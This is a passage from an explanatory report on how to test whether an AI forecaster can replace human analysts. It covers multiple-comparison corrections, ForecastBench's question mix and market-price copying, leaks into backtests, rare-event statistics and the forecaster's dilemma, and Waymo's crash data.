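In the earlier example with 100 questions, the standard error was about 0.01. The best of 100 equally skilled systems would therefore appear to lead the analysts by 0.025, as much as superforecasters led the public on ForecastBench. Choosing a system for its high score partly selects for luck, so its later scores will tend to be worse, an effect known as the winner's curse.

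The systems' results are usually correlated, since they answer the same questions and are compared with the same analysts. If the correlation between their average leads were 0.75, the expected lead of the best one would fall by half, to about 1.25 standard errors. But a bad run by the analysts would then make most of the systems look good at once. The number of systems tested should also include unpublished versions, so a vendor that tried 40 prompts on the same questions and reported the best one has tested 40 systems.

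One solution is to require stronger evidence. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so each of 100 systems would need a p-value below 0.0005. For the same 80% power, that takes about 2.8 times as many questions as a single test. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with twice that, and so on. It accepts every result up to the last one that falls below its threshold. Under suitable assumptions about how the tests depend on each other, on average at most 5% of the accepted results will be false.

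### The test of 527 ForecastBench entries

*The Copier Line*, published in August 2026, applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to ForecastBench. It compares 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, with the market price that the forecasters could see. After correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. The author uses the pseudonym Dominus, but the code is public.

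Without correction, two entries beat the price. Cassi AI's system beat it by 0.022 on the Brier score (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403, p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' median forecast beat it by 0.0173 (0.0016 to 0.0354, p = 0.017). Dominus calculates that about 90 of the 527 entries might be just as accurate as the price, and that luck alone would make about two of those look significantly better.

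Dominus still thinks it fair to read those two results uncorrected, because other people had singled out both entries weeks earlier. This argument is stronger for the superforecasters, who had earned their reputation in other tournaments, than for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute drew attention to Cassi's system because it ranked so high on the same leaderboard, and any luck that helped it rank there is largely still in the August data.

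The correction treats better and worse results separately. If Dominus had pooled them, the hundreds of clearly worse entries would have relaxed the threshold so much that both leaders would probably have passed. The 5% limit on false findings would then have applied to the collection as a whole and given little assurance about the two leaders.

The analysis also used too few bootstrap samples for any entry to pass alone. With 2,000 samples, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0005, but a single winner among 527 entries would need one below 0.0001. This didn't decide the outcome, since Cassi's p-value was well above both figures, but it is another reason not to read "none better" as proof that none is better.

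The bootstrap resamples single questions, so it ignores causes that questions share. The superforecasters' result comes from 57 questions that they answered on 21 July 2024, a few months before a US election. A correlation of only 0.01 between each pair of questions would widen their interval by a quarter, enough to include zero. Accounting for clustering could also remove some of the 442 significantly worse entries, although clustering is unlikely to explain why so many results go in the same direction.

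### Confirmation on fresh questions

The organisation can avoid most of these problems by using one set of questions to choose a system and a new set to compare it with the analysts. Luck on the first set does not carry over to independent questions, and because the second test includes only one system, the ordinary 5% threshold applies.

Metaculus picks its bot team using different questions from those it uses to compare the team with the Pros. In the fourth quarter of 2024, it used 280 questions to rank the bots and 122 others for the comparison. Partway through the previous season, a bot called mf-bot-3 ranked first in the comparison with the Pros but only 40th among the bots. It had lost 383 points by giving a 1% chance to a music award result that then happened, but the Pros hadn't been asked that question. Choosing the bot with the best record against the Pros would have meant choosing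 one whose worst mistake happened to be left out of that record.

But both sets of questions came from the same season, so a bot that guessed right about that season's news could do well on both. The confirmation questions should therefore come from a later period, with forecasts made after the organisation has chosen the system. The vendor should not change the system in between, and the organisation should count the result even if it is disappointing. If the organisation tries the runner-up after the first system fails, and then the third-place system, it is selecting a winner again.

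The organisation should also expect the winner's true edge to be smaller than its first-round lead. Suppose the systems' true edges have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, and each result has a standard error of 0.01. On average, half of any observed lead is then luck, so a winner that led by 0.03 probably has a true edge of about 0.015. Planning for 0.015 instead of 0.03 makes the confirmation test four times as large.

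## Which questions are asked and what the AI is compared with

Testing on fresh questions guards against choosing a forecaster that did well by luck, but those questions can still differ from the ones the AI will be used for. Suppose the AI beats the organisation's analysts on economic data but loses to them on one-off events such as resignations and mergers, with these average Brier scores (lower is better).

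| Type of question | AI | Analysts | AI's edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic data | 0.15 | 0.17 | +0.02 |
| One-off events | 0.16 | 0.13 | −0.03 |

The AI leads by 0.02 on data questions and trails by 0.03 on one-off events. In a test with 400 data questions and 100 one-off events, its overall lead is 0.8 × 0.02 − 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.010. If 80% of the organisation's own decisions depend on one-off events and the rest on data questions, its lead on those decisions is 0.2 × 0.02 − 0.8 × 0.03 = −0.020. The AI leads overall only when data questions make up more than 60% of the mix.

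The organisation could reweight the results afterwards, so that the 100 one-off events count for 80% of the score. That removes the bias but wastes most of the data. If all the paired differences are equally noisy, questions with weights w carry as much information as

(sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

equally weighted ones. Here that is about 154 instead of 500, so it is cheaper to choose questions in the right proportions from the start.

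### What ForecastBench asks

Paleka and colleagues reproduce a count of 6,402 questions from the paper that introduced ForecastBench in 2024.

| Source | Type | Questions | Share | Largest topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED (armed conflicts) | Dataset | 3,220 | 50% | Security and defence (all) |
| Polymarket | Market | 914 | 14% | Sports (468) |
| Metaculus | Market | 722 | 11% | Science and technology (172) |
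| Yahoo Finance | Dataset | 509 | 8% | Economics and business (all) |
| Wikipedia | Dataset | 428 | 7% | Health and biology (215) |
| Manifold | Market | 372 | 6% | Unclassified (151) |
| FRED (economic statistics) | Dataset | 166 | 3% | Economics and business (all) |
| DBnomics | Dataset | 52 | 1% | Environment and energy (all) |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Market | 19 | 0.3% | Unclassified (6) |

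Half the questions come from a single database and follow a few templates, and many of these are about whether conflict will increase in some region. Security and defence makes up 52% of all questions, economics and business 14%, sports 11%, and politics and governance only 5%. The questions from prediction markets reflect what each platform's users enjoy. Manifold's, for example, include "Will I go to the gym today?"

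The 2024 count overstates how much conflict data affects the leaderboard. According to *The Copier Line*, by August 2026 each round had 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions, and the overall score gave the two types equal weight. The dataset questions still came from the same five sources. If a round drew them in proportion to the 2024 count, conflict questions would make up 74% of the dataset half and 37% of the overall score. The Forecasting Research Institute said in July that it would update the dataset questions in the autumn.

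The way questions are weighted can change a Brier score even when the forecasts stay the same. ForecastBench's 2025 conference slides list 422 dataset questions and 76 market questions in the set that superforecasters answered. The superforecasters' Brier score is 0.111 if every question has the same weight and 0.096 if the two question types do. Both figures circulate, so a vendor could compare its own score with whichever makes its AI look better.

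Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster led the superforecasters by 0.0034 on that set when every question counted once. The scores that Alur and colleagues report imply that it was ahead by about 0.0042 on the dataset questions and behind by 0.0013 on the market questions. Weighting the two types equally would cut its lead to 0.0015, and the superforecasters would win if market questions made up more than about 77% of the questions. These gaps are all small enough to be chance, but a large enough share of market questions would have changed who was reported as coming first.

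Giving dataset and market questions equal weight also makes the overall score depend heavily on a small number of market questions. By August 2026, 521 of the superforecasters' dataset questions had resolved, but only 57 of their market questions had. If scores on both types were equally noisy, those 57 questions would contribute 90% of the overall score's variance, and the score from all 578 questions would be about as precise as a simple average over 205.

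Differences between topics can be larger than differences between models. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, four Claude models had overall Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192 on events after their training data, while Claude Opus 4.1's scores ranged from 0.102 on geopolitics to 0.205 on sports. Some of that range reflects how hard the topics were, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 on the same geopolitics questions, its worst result on any topic with enough questions. Thirty-four geopolitics questions are too few to show that Opus 4.1 is better at the topic, but the results show how easily someone could reverse a ranking of models by choosing the topic.

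### When the AI can see the market price

For each market question, ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so an entrant can do well by repeating that price. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5 was the best model in an earlier update, with a Brier score of 0.101. The Forecasting Research Institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. Its forecast matched the market price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, according to a passage quoted in Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

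A useful benchmark would therefore show what a pure copier scores. *The Copier Line* calculates this on the Brier Index, which comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The figures below are for market questions in August 2026, adjusted for difficulty.

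| Forecaster | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| Institute's baseline models, with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Copier of the price shown | 70.93 | 0.085 |
| Copier of the price on the due date | 72.26 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

Seeing the market price raised the baseline models' scores by about 16 points, but they would have scored higher still by submitting that price unchanged. Of 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no higher than copying the price shown would have. The superforecasters scored 4.67 points more than copying the price would have, and Cassi's system scored 5.67 points more.

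Those margins are a little generous. Because some AI entrants can search the web and might find the current price, the institute scores them against the price on the due date. Compared with copying the due-date price, the margins fall to about 3.3 and 4.3 points. The tests of 527 entries also used the due-date price as the reference.

Index scores from different dates aren't comparable. The superforecasters' published market score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts were two years old and their lead over the market hadn't changed. The average market question in the pool had become harder, which lowered everyone's score. The two tables can therefore show that an AI has overtaken the superforecasters, but the difference between its April and August scores doesn't measure its progress.

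An AI that forecasts well when it can see the market price may not forecast well without it. Alur and colleagues tested this on ForecastBench's 76 market questions, where lower scores are better. Their system scored 0.075 with the price and 0.085 when they withheld it and blocked the main prediction-market sites. The price alone scored 0.096, so the system contributed something beyond the price. But the superforecasters, who had also seen prices, scored 0.074. An organisation whose decisions have no market price should test the system without prices, because that is the version it would use.

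An AI that forecasts less accurately than the market can still improve on the market price when the two are combined. On a harder set of 1,610 questions about politics, economics and technology, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111, where lower is better. A weighted average of about two parts price to one part AI scored 0.106. The questions came from only 322 markets, each asked at five dates, so they provide less independent evidence than 1,610 separate markets would. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) found much less benefit from adding general-purpose models over 25 ForecastBench rounds. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much as those models, but their forecasts were available for only one round.

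Paleka and colleagues suggest openly giving every AI the human forecast and measuring only how much the AI improves on it. This suits an organisation that will keep paying for human forecasts, but not one that plans to replace them with the AI's.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, has published two critiques of ForecastBench, one in April 2026 and one a week after the institute's July announcement.

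Its main criticism is that the human baseline is fixed, which the institute had listed as a caveat. Thirty-nine superforecasters made one set of forecasts in July 2024. To compare them with AI systems that answered later questions, the institute subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. For market questions, that estimate is the Brier score of the market price, so the institute compares the superforecasters' lead over the 2024 market with an AI's lead over the 2026 market. This works if the market is as hard to beat now as it was then. The comparison understates the AI's relative skill if prices have become more accurate and overstates it if they have become less accurate.

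Two checks give the adjustment some support. In the institute's simulations, rankings by difficulty-adjusted scores correlated at 0.91 with forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores. *The Copier Line* also checked whether the superforecasters had happened to get market questions where the price is easy to beat. Correcting for their mix of questions changed their lead over the market only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. Neither check can show whether people would forecast better or worse today, but the planned new round could.

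The second complaint is about how the superforecasters worked. Good Judgment says they answered many questions under severe time pressure, without teams, and that each question had only about eight forecasters. A basic client commission has at least 16, who discuss the question and update their forecasts as news arrives. Good Judgment cites a randomised trial by the Good Judgment Project in which teams consistently beat individuals. If so, "parity with superforecasters" means parity with a weaker version of what clients can buy. One reader of *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that the comparison is unfair to the AI, because the institute compares a single model's forecast with the median of a crowd. Both objections are fair, because each concerns a different comparison. A test for a handover should compare the AI with the analysts as they normally work, with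 their meetings, updates and usual number of people.

Good Judgment's third objection is that its clients ask other kinds of questions, about new geopolitical situations with little data, and often want a range of outcomes instead of a yes or no. The institute planned to add questions that ask for a range of numbers. Developers also now know the dataset templates and can tune their systems to them, which the superforecasters couldn't do in 2024. Good Judgment says it hasn't found AI equal to superforecasters in its client work, but it admits that the sample is small, and it gives no scores.

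The institute doesn't appear to have replied to Good Judgment directly. In July, Good Judgment supported its case by saying that Metaculus' Pros had led AI by a large margin in every quarterly contest, but that was no longer true of the spring and summer 2026 seasons. Its three best objections don't depend on that claim, and an organisation can deal with all of them by running its own test.

### The Federal Reserve test

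Good Judgment prefers a July 2026 Financial Times test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The AI's forecasts were a backtest starting in November 2024, with controls meant to keep out later information. According to Good Judgment, the AI matched the market and the superforecasters beat both. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, also writes that AI was no better or worse than the market on rate decisions.

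The AI may have tied because it followed the market. In its explanation for the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and before the September 2025 meeting it named two of them as starting points. Nearly identical forecasts get nearly identical scores, so such a tie is little evidence of whether the AI could replace an economist where no market exists.

The superforecasters' lead needs as much caution. Before the September 2025 meeting, they kept their forecast of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90% for a time. The Fed did cut rates. But if the market price was 93% and was exactly right, someone who said 100% would still have looked better 93% of the time. They would have to get 42 such calls right in a row before the chance of doing so by luck fell below 5%. The Fed has eight scheduled meetings a year, so that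 would take more than five years even if every meeting looked this certain.

There were only about 13 meetings between November 2024 and April 2026. Superforecasters have a longer record on rate decisions. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* reports that an earlier Financial Times analysis found them 30% more accurate than futures markets in 2024 and 2025. Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar* quotes the newspaper as finding that they also led in 2023, and its *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* adds a comparison over 25 central bank meetings. This repeated success is better evidence than any single year. But central banks respond to the same inflation and often move together, so the 25 meetings are fewer than 25 independent events. The record also covers only one narrow kind of question, on which the superforecasters can see the market price.

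### How backtests leak answers

Paleka and colleagues describe three ways in which later information gets into a backtest.

The choice of questions can reveal their answers. Suppose that in 2025 someone tests an AI on a 2021 question, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question has already resolved, the answer must be no. A question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can resolve early only if the war happens, so if it has already resolved, the answer must be yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known benchmark had this flaw, and at least 10% in another. Testers can avoid it by using only questions for which either answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

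Search engines can also leak later information, even when results are restricted by date. A search restricted to January to September 2024 returned a page dated 14 January that highlighted the Nobel Peace Prize awarded to the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo that October. Publishers update pages without changing the date, and old articles can carry new sidebars. Even correctly dated results can hint at later events, because a modern search engine ranks old pages using what became important later. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently showed the city's virology institute.

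A model's stated knowledge cutoff, the date its training data supposedly ends, is also unreliable. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November 2023. They couldn't rule out that the model had guessed, because the press had discussed the visit in October. A model's release date is a safer limit on what it knows, as long as nobody has since added newer facts to its standing instructions.

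Very little leakage can produce a false lead. If the answers to 3% of the questions have leaked to an AI that would otherwise score 0.11, its average score improves by 0.0033, which is about the size of the AIA Forecaster's lead over the superforecasters.

### The AIA Forecaster's backtest and live test

Alur and colleagues checked more carefully than most for search results that contained later information, using a second AI model to flag them. Removing the flagged results worsened their system's score by 0.0002. Replacing the system's forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags worsened it by 0.0007. Both changes are much smaller than the system's lead of 0.0034. The system also stayed ahead when they recalibrated the superforecasters' forecasts in the same way as its own.

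The checks depend on how many leaks the second model caught. People audited 502 search results and found 25 leaks, nine of which the model had missed. About 2.1% of the results it had passed as clean contained a leak, so the paper's estimate that 1.65% of all results leaked looks too low. The cutoff of OpenAI's o3, the model underneath the system, is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as May 2024 in one place and October 2023 in another. Both dates come before the July 2024 questions, but OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so the backtest fails the stricter rule based on release dates.

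Leaked information made another model's backtest badly misleading. OpenAI's OSS-120b scored 0.108 on the harder question set, better than the market price's 0.111 and far better than most other models. But an audit found that 17% of its news searches had leaked information about the answers, affecting 57% of the questions, and Alur and colleagues called the result a mirage.

They also ran a live test, in which answers could not leak because the outcomes were not yet known. Their system forecast open prediction markets between 15 and 21 August 2025, and they scored the 64 markets that had closed by 26 August. The system scored 0.100, compared with 0.111 for the market price, which was the only baseline. If the paired differences had a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error would be 0.019, nearly twice the system's lead of 0.011, and confirming a true lead of that size would take almost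 1,200 questions.

Live tests can also have an early-resolution problem. "Will the minister resign by December?" can resolve yes in August but can't resolve no until December. The questions resolved by August will therefore include too many yeses, and scoring them then favours forecasters who lean towards yes. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.361 on the 64 markets when it couldn't search, much worse than always saying 50%, and an excess of early yeses may partly explain this. To avoid the problem, an organisation should group questions by deadline and score each group only once its deadline has passed.

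Backtests are still useful for discarding weak systems quickly, but a handover from human to AI judgment should not rest on one. In *AI Forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus doesn't accept backtests as conclusive evidence that any bot equals top forecasters.

### Drawing the test from the decisions themselves

An organisation planning a handover can start by listing every relevant decision that its analysts informed over the past year. The list has to include routine decisions, because people tend to remember the dramatic ones. For each decision, the organisation records what the analysts had to forecast, how far ahead, and what information they had. It then writes new questions about the future in the same proportions. If a third of the analysts' forecasts concerned regulators and half looked six months ahead, the same should be true of the new questions.

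The time horizon is the hardest part to match. ForecastBench includes questions with horizons from a week to ten years, but Good Judgment points out that most of those resolved so far are at the shortest horizons. An AI that is good at interpreting this week's news may be no better than people at forecasting next year's events. An organisation can report the paired differences separately for each horizon and hand over short-range forecasts to the AI first, while the longer questions remain open. Adding more short questions would narrow the interval without providing evidence about the long ones.

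Some decisions depend on conditional forecasts, such as whether sales will fall if the company raises its price. These can be scored only if the condition comes true. If the company raises prices in a quarter of the cases, it needs four times as many questions to get the same number of scored forecasts. Good results on ordinary questions are weak evidence that an AI will do well on conditional ones. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on them.

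Most organisations make too few decisions to supply the hundreds of questions a test needs, so they may want software to write more. Bosse and colleagues built a system that starts from "seeds", such as news articles or company reports. AI agents research each seed and propose questions, and other agents reject any that are vague, trivial or hard to resolve. The system wrote 14,073 questions from 2,500 seeds and kept 1,499. An organisation could use its own briefing papers as seeds to keep the topics close to its work.

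Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the finished questions should be annulled (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%) and that the automatic resolver gets about 5% wrong (1.6% to 9.8%). Human forecasters who reviewed 149 of the questions rejected 8% as flawed and another 17% as trivial or uninteresting. The questions resolved within about ten weeks of the forecasts, and 8% concerned diplomacy over the war in Gaza, so the system doesn't remove the problems of short horizons and shared causes. Filtering out questions that an agent can't resolve from the web may also exclude questions about the private facts on which many business decisions depend.

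Wrong resolutions do more harm than their number suggests, because they penalise confident forecasts that were right. If a share e of outcomes is recorded wrongly, in either direction, an event with true probability q is recorded as a yes with probability

q + e(1 − 2q).

Suppose the true probability is 90%, the AI forecasts 90% and the analysts forecast 80%. The AI's edge is 0.010, and detecting it with 80% power takes about 220 such questions if all are resolved correctly. If 2% of outcomes are wrong, the measured edge falls to 0.007 and the number of questions needed rises to about 550. If 5% are wrong, the recorded probability is 86%, the edge falls to 0.002 and about 7,400 questions are needed. The 2% case is closer to what Bosse and colleagues found: in the hand-checked sample of 100, two resolutions had yes and no reversed and two should have been annulled.

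Checking resolutions by hand took an average of 13 minutes each, so checking 500 questions would take about 108 hours. That is less work than asking several thousand more questions. If it is still too much, the organisation can check the questions on which the automatic resolvers disagree (131 of the 1,499) and a random sample of the rest. The person checking shouldn't know what either side forecast. Rechecking only the AI's worst misses will find real errors, but every correction will improve the AI's score.

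## Rare events with high stakes

A test drawn from an organisation's own decisions will still contain few of the events it fears most. Suppose the organisation has staff in 20 countries and must decide every day whether a coup is likely enough to justify bringing them home. Its analysts put the risk in a typical country at about 1 in 10,000 per day. An AI's good results on 500 questions about interest rates and resignations are very little evidence of how well it would forecast coups. Even if all 500 questions were about whether a coup would happen in a given country on a given day, there would probably be no coup on any of those days.

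### The rule of three

An uneventful record does limit how common an event can be. If the event has the same chance r of happening in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which an uneventful record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − r) = −3.0.

For small rates, ln(1 − r) is approximately −r, which gives r ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 uneventful trials, the rate could still be as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 uneventful trials, or about four years of daily observations in 20 countries. If one coup happens in that time, the bound rises to 4.7/n and the requirement to about 47,000. The real requirement is higher still, because calm days tend to come in long runs and so aren't independent trials.

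Suppose an AI gives 0.1% to each of 300 events and none of them happens. The true rate could still be ten times its forecast. It would take 3,000 such events, with none happening, to bring the upper bound on the true rate down to 0.1%. But an AI whose 0.1% forecasts were exactly right would fail this test about 95% of the time, because at least one of the 3,000 events would usually happen.

Drug regulators require the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers who see "no events" should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same applies to an AI that forecasts fraud or computer intrusions, because an event that nobody discovers is counted as a case in which nothing happened.

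### How average scores hide skill on rare events

When a test mixes common and rare events, the common ones dominate the average Brier score, where lower is better. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a test with 50 questions at even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance.

| Forecaster | Even-odds questions | Rare events | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the base rate | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.149 |
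| Foresees every rare event perfectly | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Is somewhat better at even-odds questions | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 |

Predicting the rare events perfectly improves the average Brier score by 0.024, about half as much as a moderate improvement on the other questions. If the rare events happened 0.1% of the time instead of 5%, it would improve the average by only 0.0005. A benchmark that ranks systems by average Brier score will therefore barely reflect whether they can foresee disasters.

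The Brier score can also favor forecasters who rule disasters out. *The problem with the Brier score* gives the example of an event with a 10% chance, for which one forecaster says 0% and another says 25%. The 0% forecast gets the better expected score because it is closer in percentage points. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) uses a true probability of 0.1%, similar to an estimate made for the area around L'Aquila, Italy, just before its 2009 earthquake. At that probability, a forecast of zero would get a better expected score than any forecast above 0.2%.

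*The problem with the Brier score* calls this preference a mistake, but whether it is one depends on the decision. The Brier score ranks forecasts correctly if the price of protection is equally likely to be anything from zero to the full loss, but protection against disasters usually costs a small part of the loss. If protection costs 5% of the loss and the true risk is 10%, it is worth buying, and a forecast of 25% would lead someone to buy it while a forecast of 0% would not.

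### Telling 1% from 0.1%

Suppose the AI gives every event in a set a 1% chance, the analysts give each 0.1%, and the AI is right. Its edge is 0.009², or 0.000081. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting that edge with 80% power takes about 3,000 questions, of which about 30 will resolve yes.

A likelihood ratio can separate the two forecasts much sooner. The organisation starts out undecided between 1% and 0.1%. Each event that happens multiplies the odds in favour of 1% by 10, which is 0.01/0.001. Each one that doesn't multiplies them by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. The logarithm of these odds is the difference between the two forecasters' total log scores, and if 1% is true it rises on average by

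0.01 × ln(10) + 0.99 × ln(0.991) = 0.014

per question. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to a logarithm of 3.0, so the expected total reaches that level after about 210 questions.

That figure is an average. A set of 210 questions would typically contain about two events, which gives odds of only 15 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 takes at least three events, and the chance of getting them is 36%. To raise that chance to 80%, the organisation needs about 550 questions.

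| Standard of evidence | Questions | Expected events |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, one-sided test with 80% power | 3,000 | 30 |
| Log score, same test | 1,650 | 17 |
| Odds of 20 to 1, with an 80% chance | 550 | 5 or 6 |
| Odds of 20 to 1, on average | 210 | 2 |

The methods need different amounts of data largely because they have to rule out different true rates. The AI has the better expected Brier score whenever the true rate is above 0.55%, halfway between the forecasts, so the Brier test has to distinguish 1% from 0.55%. The log score favours the AI above 0.39%, which is easier to distinguish from 1%. The likelihood ratio needs the least data because it compares only two possible rates, exactly 1% and exactly 0.1%. But if the true rate is 0.5%, it will eventually show overwhelming support for 1%, although 0.1% is closer in percentage points.

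Sebastian Lerch and three other statisticians explain the log score's advantage in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. Neyman and Pearson proved that when one of two forecasts is exactly right, no test has more power than one based on the likelihood ratio. A test based on log scores comes close. In one of the paper's simulations, the log-score test had much higher power than tests that gave extra weight to extreme outcomes.

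For forecasts of 0.1% and 0.01%, every number of questions in the table is about ten times as large. Some platforms can't provide that evidence at any sample size. Metaculus, for example, doesn't accept forecasts below 0.1%, so it can't show whether someone can tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000.

### When a single event decides the result

The drawback of the log score's sensitivity is that one event can outweigh hundreds of uneventful questions. In the example, the analysts gain 0.009 on the AI each time nothing happens and lose 2.3 when an event occurs, so a single event cancels their gains from about 250 uneventful questions. After 210 questions without an event, the odds would be about 7 to 1 in favour of the analysts, though such a run has a 12% chance even if the AI's 1% forecast is right. With three events in those 210 questions, the odds would be about 150 to 1 in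 favour of the AI.

Earthquake researchers have the same difficulty. Serafini and colleagues note that a few observations can have too much influence on scores based on likelihoods.

A wrongly recorded event affects the scores as much as a real one. If 2% of resolutions have yes and no reversed, as in the hand-checked sample described earlier, events with a 1% chance will appear to happen about 3% of the time, and two out of three recorded disasters will be mistakes. Events with a true chance of 0.1% will appear to happen 2.1% of the time, so the AI's forecast of 1% would score better even if the analysts were right. Paleka and colleagues show that when resolutions contain errors, forecasters can improve their log scores by avoiding extreme probabilities. The organisation should check every yes by hand, since at these rates there would be only about six among 210 questions.

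### The forecaster's dilemma

People often evaluate forecasts only after a disaster. Lerch and colleagues show that this rewards forecasters who always predict disaster, a problem they call the forecaster's dilemma.

The simulation generated 10,000 partly predictable outcomes with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster knew the predictable part. Another always forecast the long-run average, zero. An "extremist" always added 2.5 to the first forecaster's number. The table gives the average squared error, where lower is better.

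| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the predictable part | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always forecasts the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on extreme outcomes. Using a proper score doesn't help if someone has already discarded the ordinary cases, since the extremist also won on the largest 5% of outcomes under the log score, which is proper.

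The same thing happens with yes/no questions. Suppose 1,000 events each have a 1% chance and ten of them happen. One forecaster always says 90% and another correctly says 1%. On the ten events that happened, the first forecaster has a Brier score of 0.01 and the second 0.98. Over all 1,000, the first scores 0.80 and the second 0.01.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* describes how economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis gained a reputation for superior forecasting. That reputation was weak evidence of skill without a count of their false alarms. Judging forecasters only by the disasters that happen can also punish careful people, because an earthquake that follows a forecast of 0.1% does not by itself show that the forecast was wrong. After the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter over the lack of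 a warning. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

An organisation can avoid the dilemma by selecting cases based on the forecast rather than the outcome. For instance, it can examine every case where the AI gave a coup more than a 5% chance and count how often one followed. A review prompted by a disaster should include all forecasts of the same kind, including the false alarms. Lerch and colleagues also tested scores that emphasise extreme outcomes but remain proper. When they applied these scores to all the cases, the extremist again ranked last.

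### What self-driving cars have shown

Driving provides far more trials than forecasting does. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles self-driving cars would need to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rate per 100 million miles, 2013 | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
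| Miles with none, to show a rate no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% lower, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure of 275 million miles comes from the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before selling the cars.

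*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This matters little for the 11 billion miles, over which about 99 people would die, but more for a much safer car. If a car reduced deaths by 80%, RAND's formula would require about 180 million miles, fewer than the 275 million needed even if no one died. An exact calculation gives about 580 million.

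The robotaxi company Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with those expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts below are based on its published figures.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
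| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

There are now enough miles for all three outcomes. Even for serious injuries, with only three crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction would be about 85% to 99% if the human rate were known exactly. Some cases may be missing because Waymo uses police reports to classify injuries as serious, and it can't always get the reports in time.

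Waymo counts deaths within the other categories but gives no separate figure, because it hasn't yet driven enough miles to detect a significant difference. If its cars reduce deaths by 80%, detecting that would take roughly 580 million miles at the 2013 national death rate, although the rate on its city streets may differ. An earlier update from Waymo (2026) covered a little over 220 million miles to the end of March. At about 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would reach 580 million around the start of 2028.

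Data are also thin for some conditions and types of crash. The comparison covers only surface streets, not freeways, in cities that get little snow. Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against 13 expected, a difference that is not statistically significant.

Waymo collected most of this evidence by carrying passengers, after it had decided on other grounds that the cars were safe enough. Kalra and Paddock had expected something similar and recommended pilot programmes, with regulations that change as evidence arrives. An organisation using an AI forecaster may also get its evidence about rare events mostly after the handover, so it needs a limited trial that it can reverse. It will collect that evidence much more slowly than a fleet of cars does.

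### Ultra-reliable software

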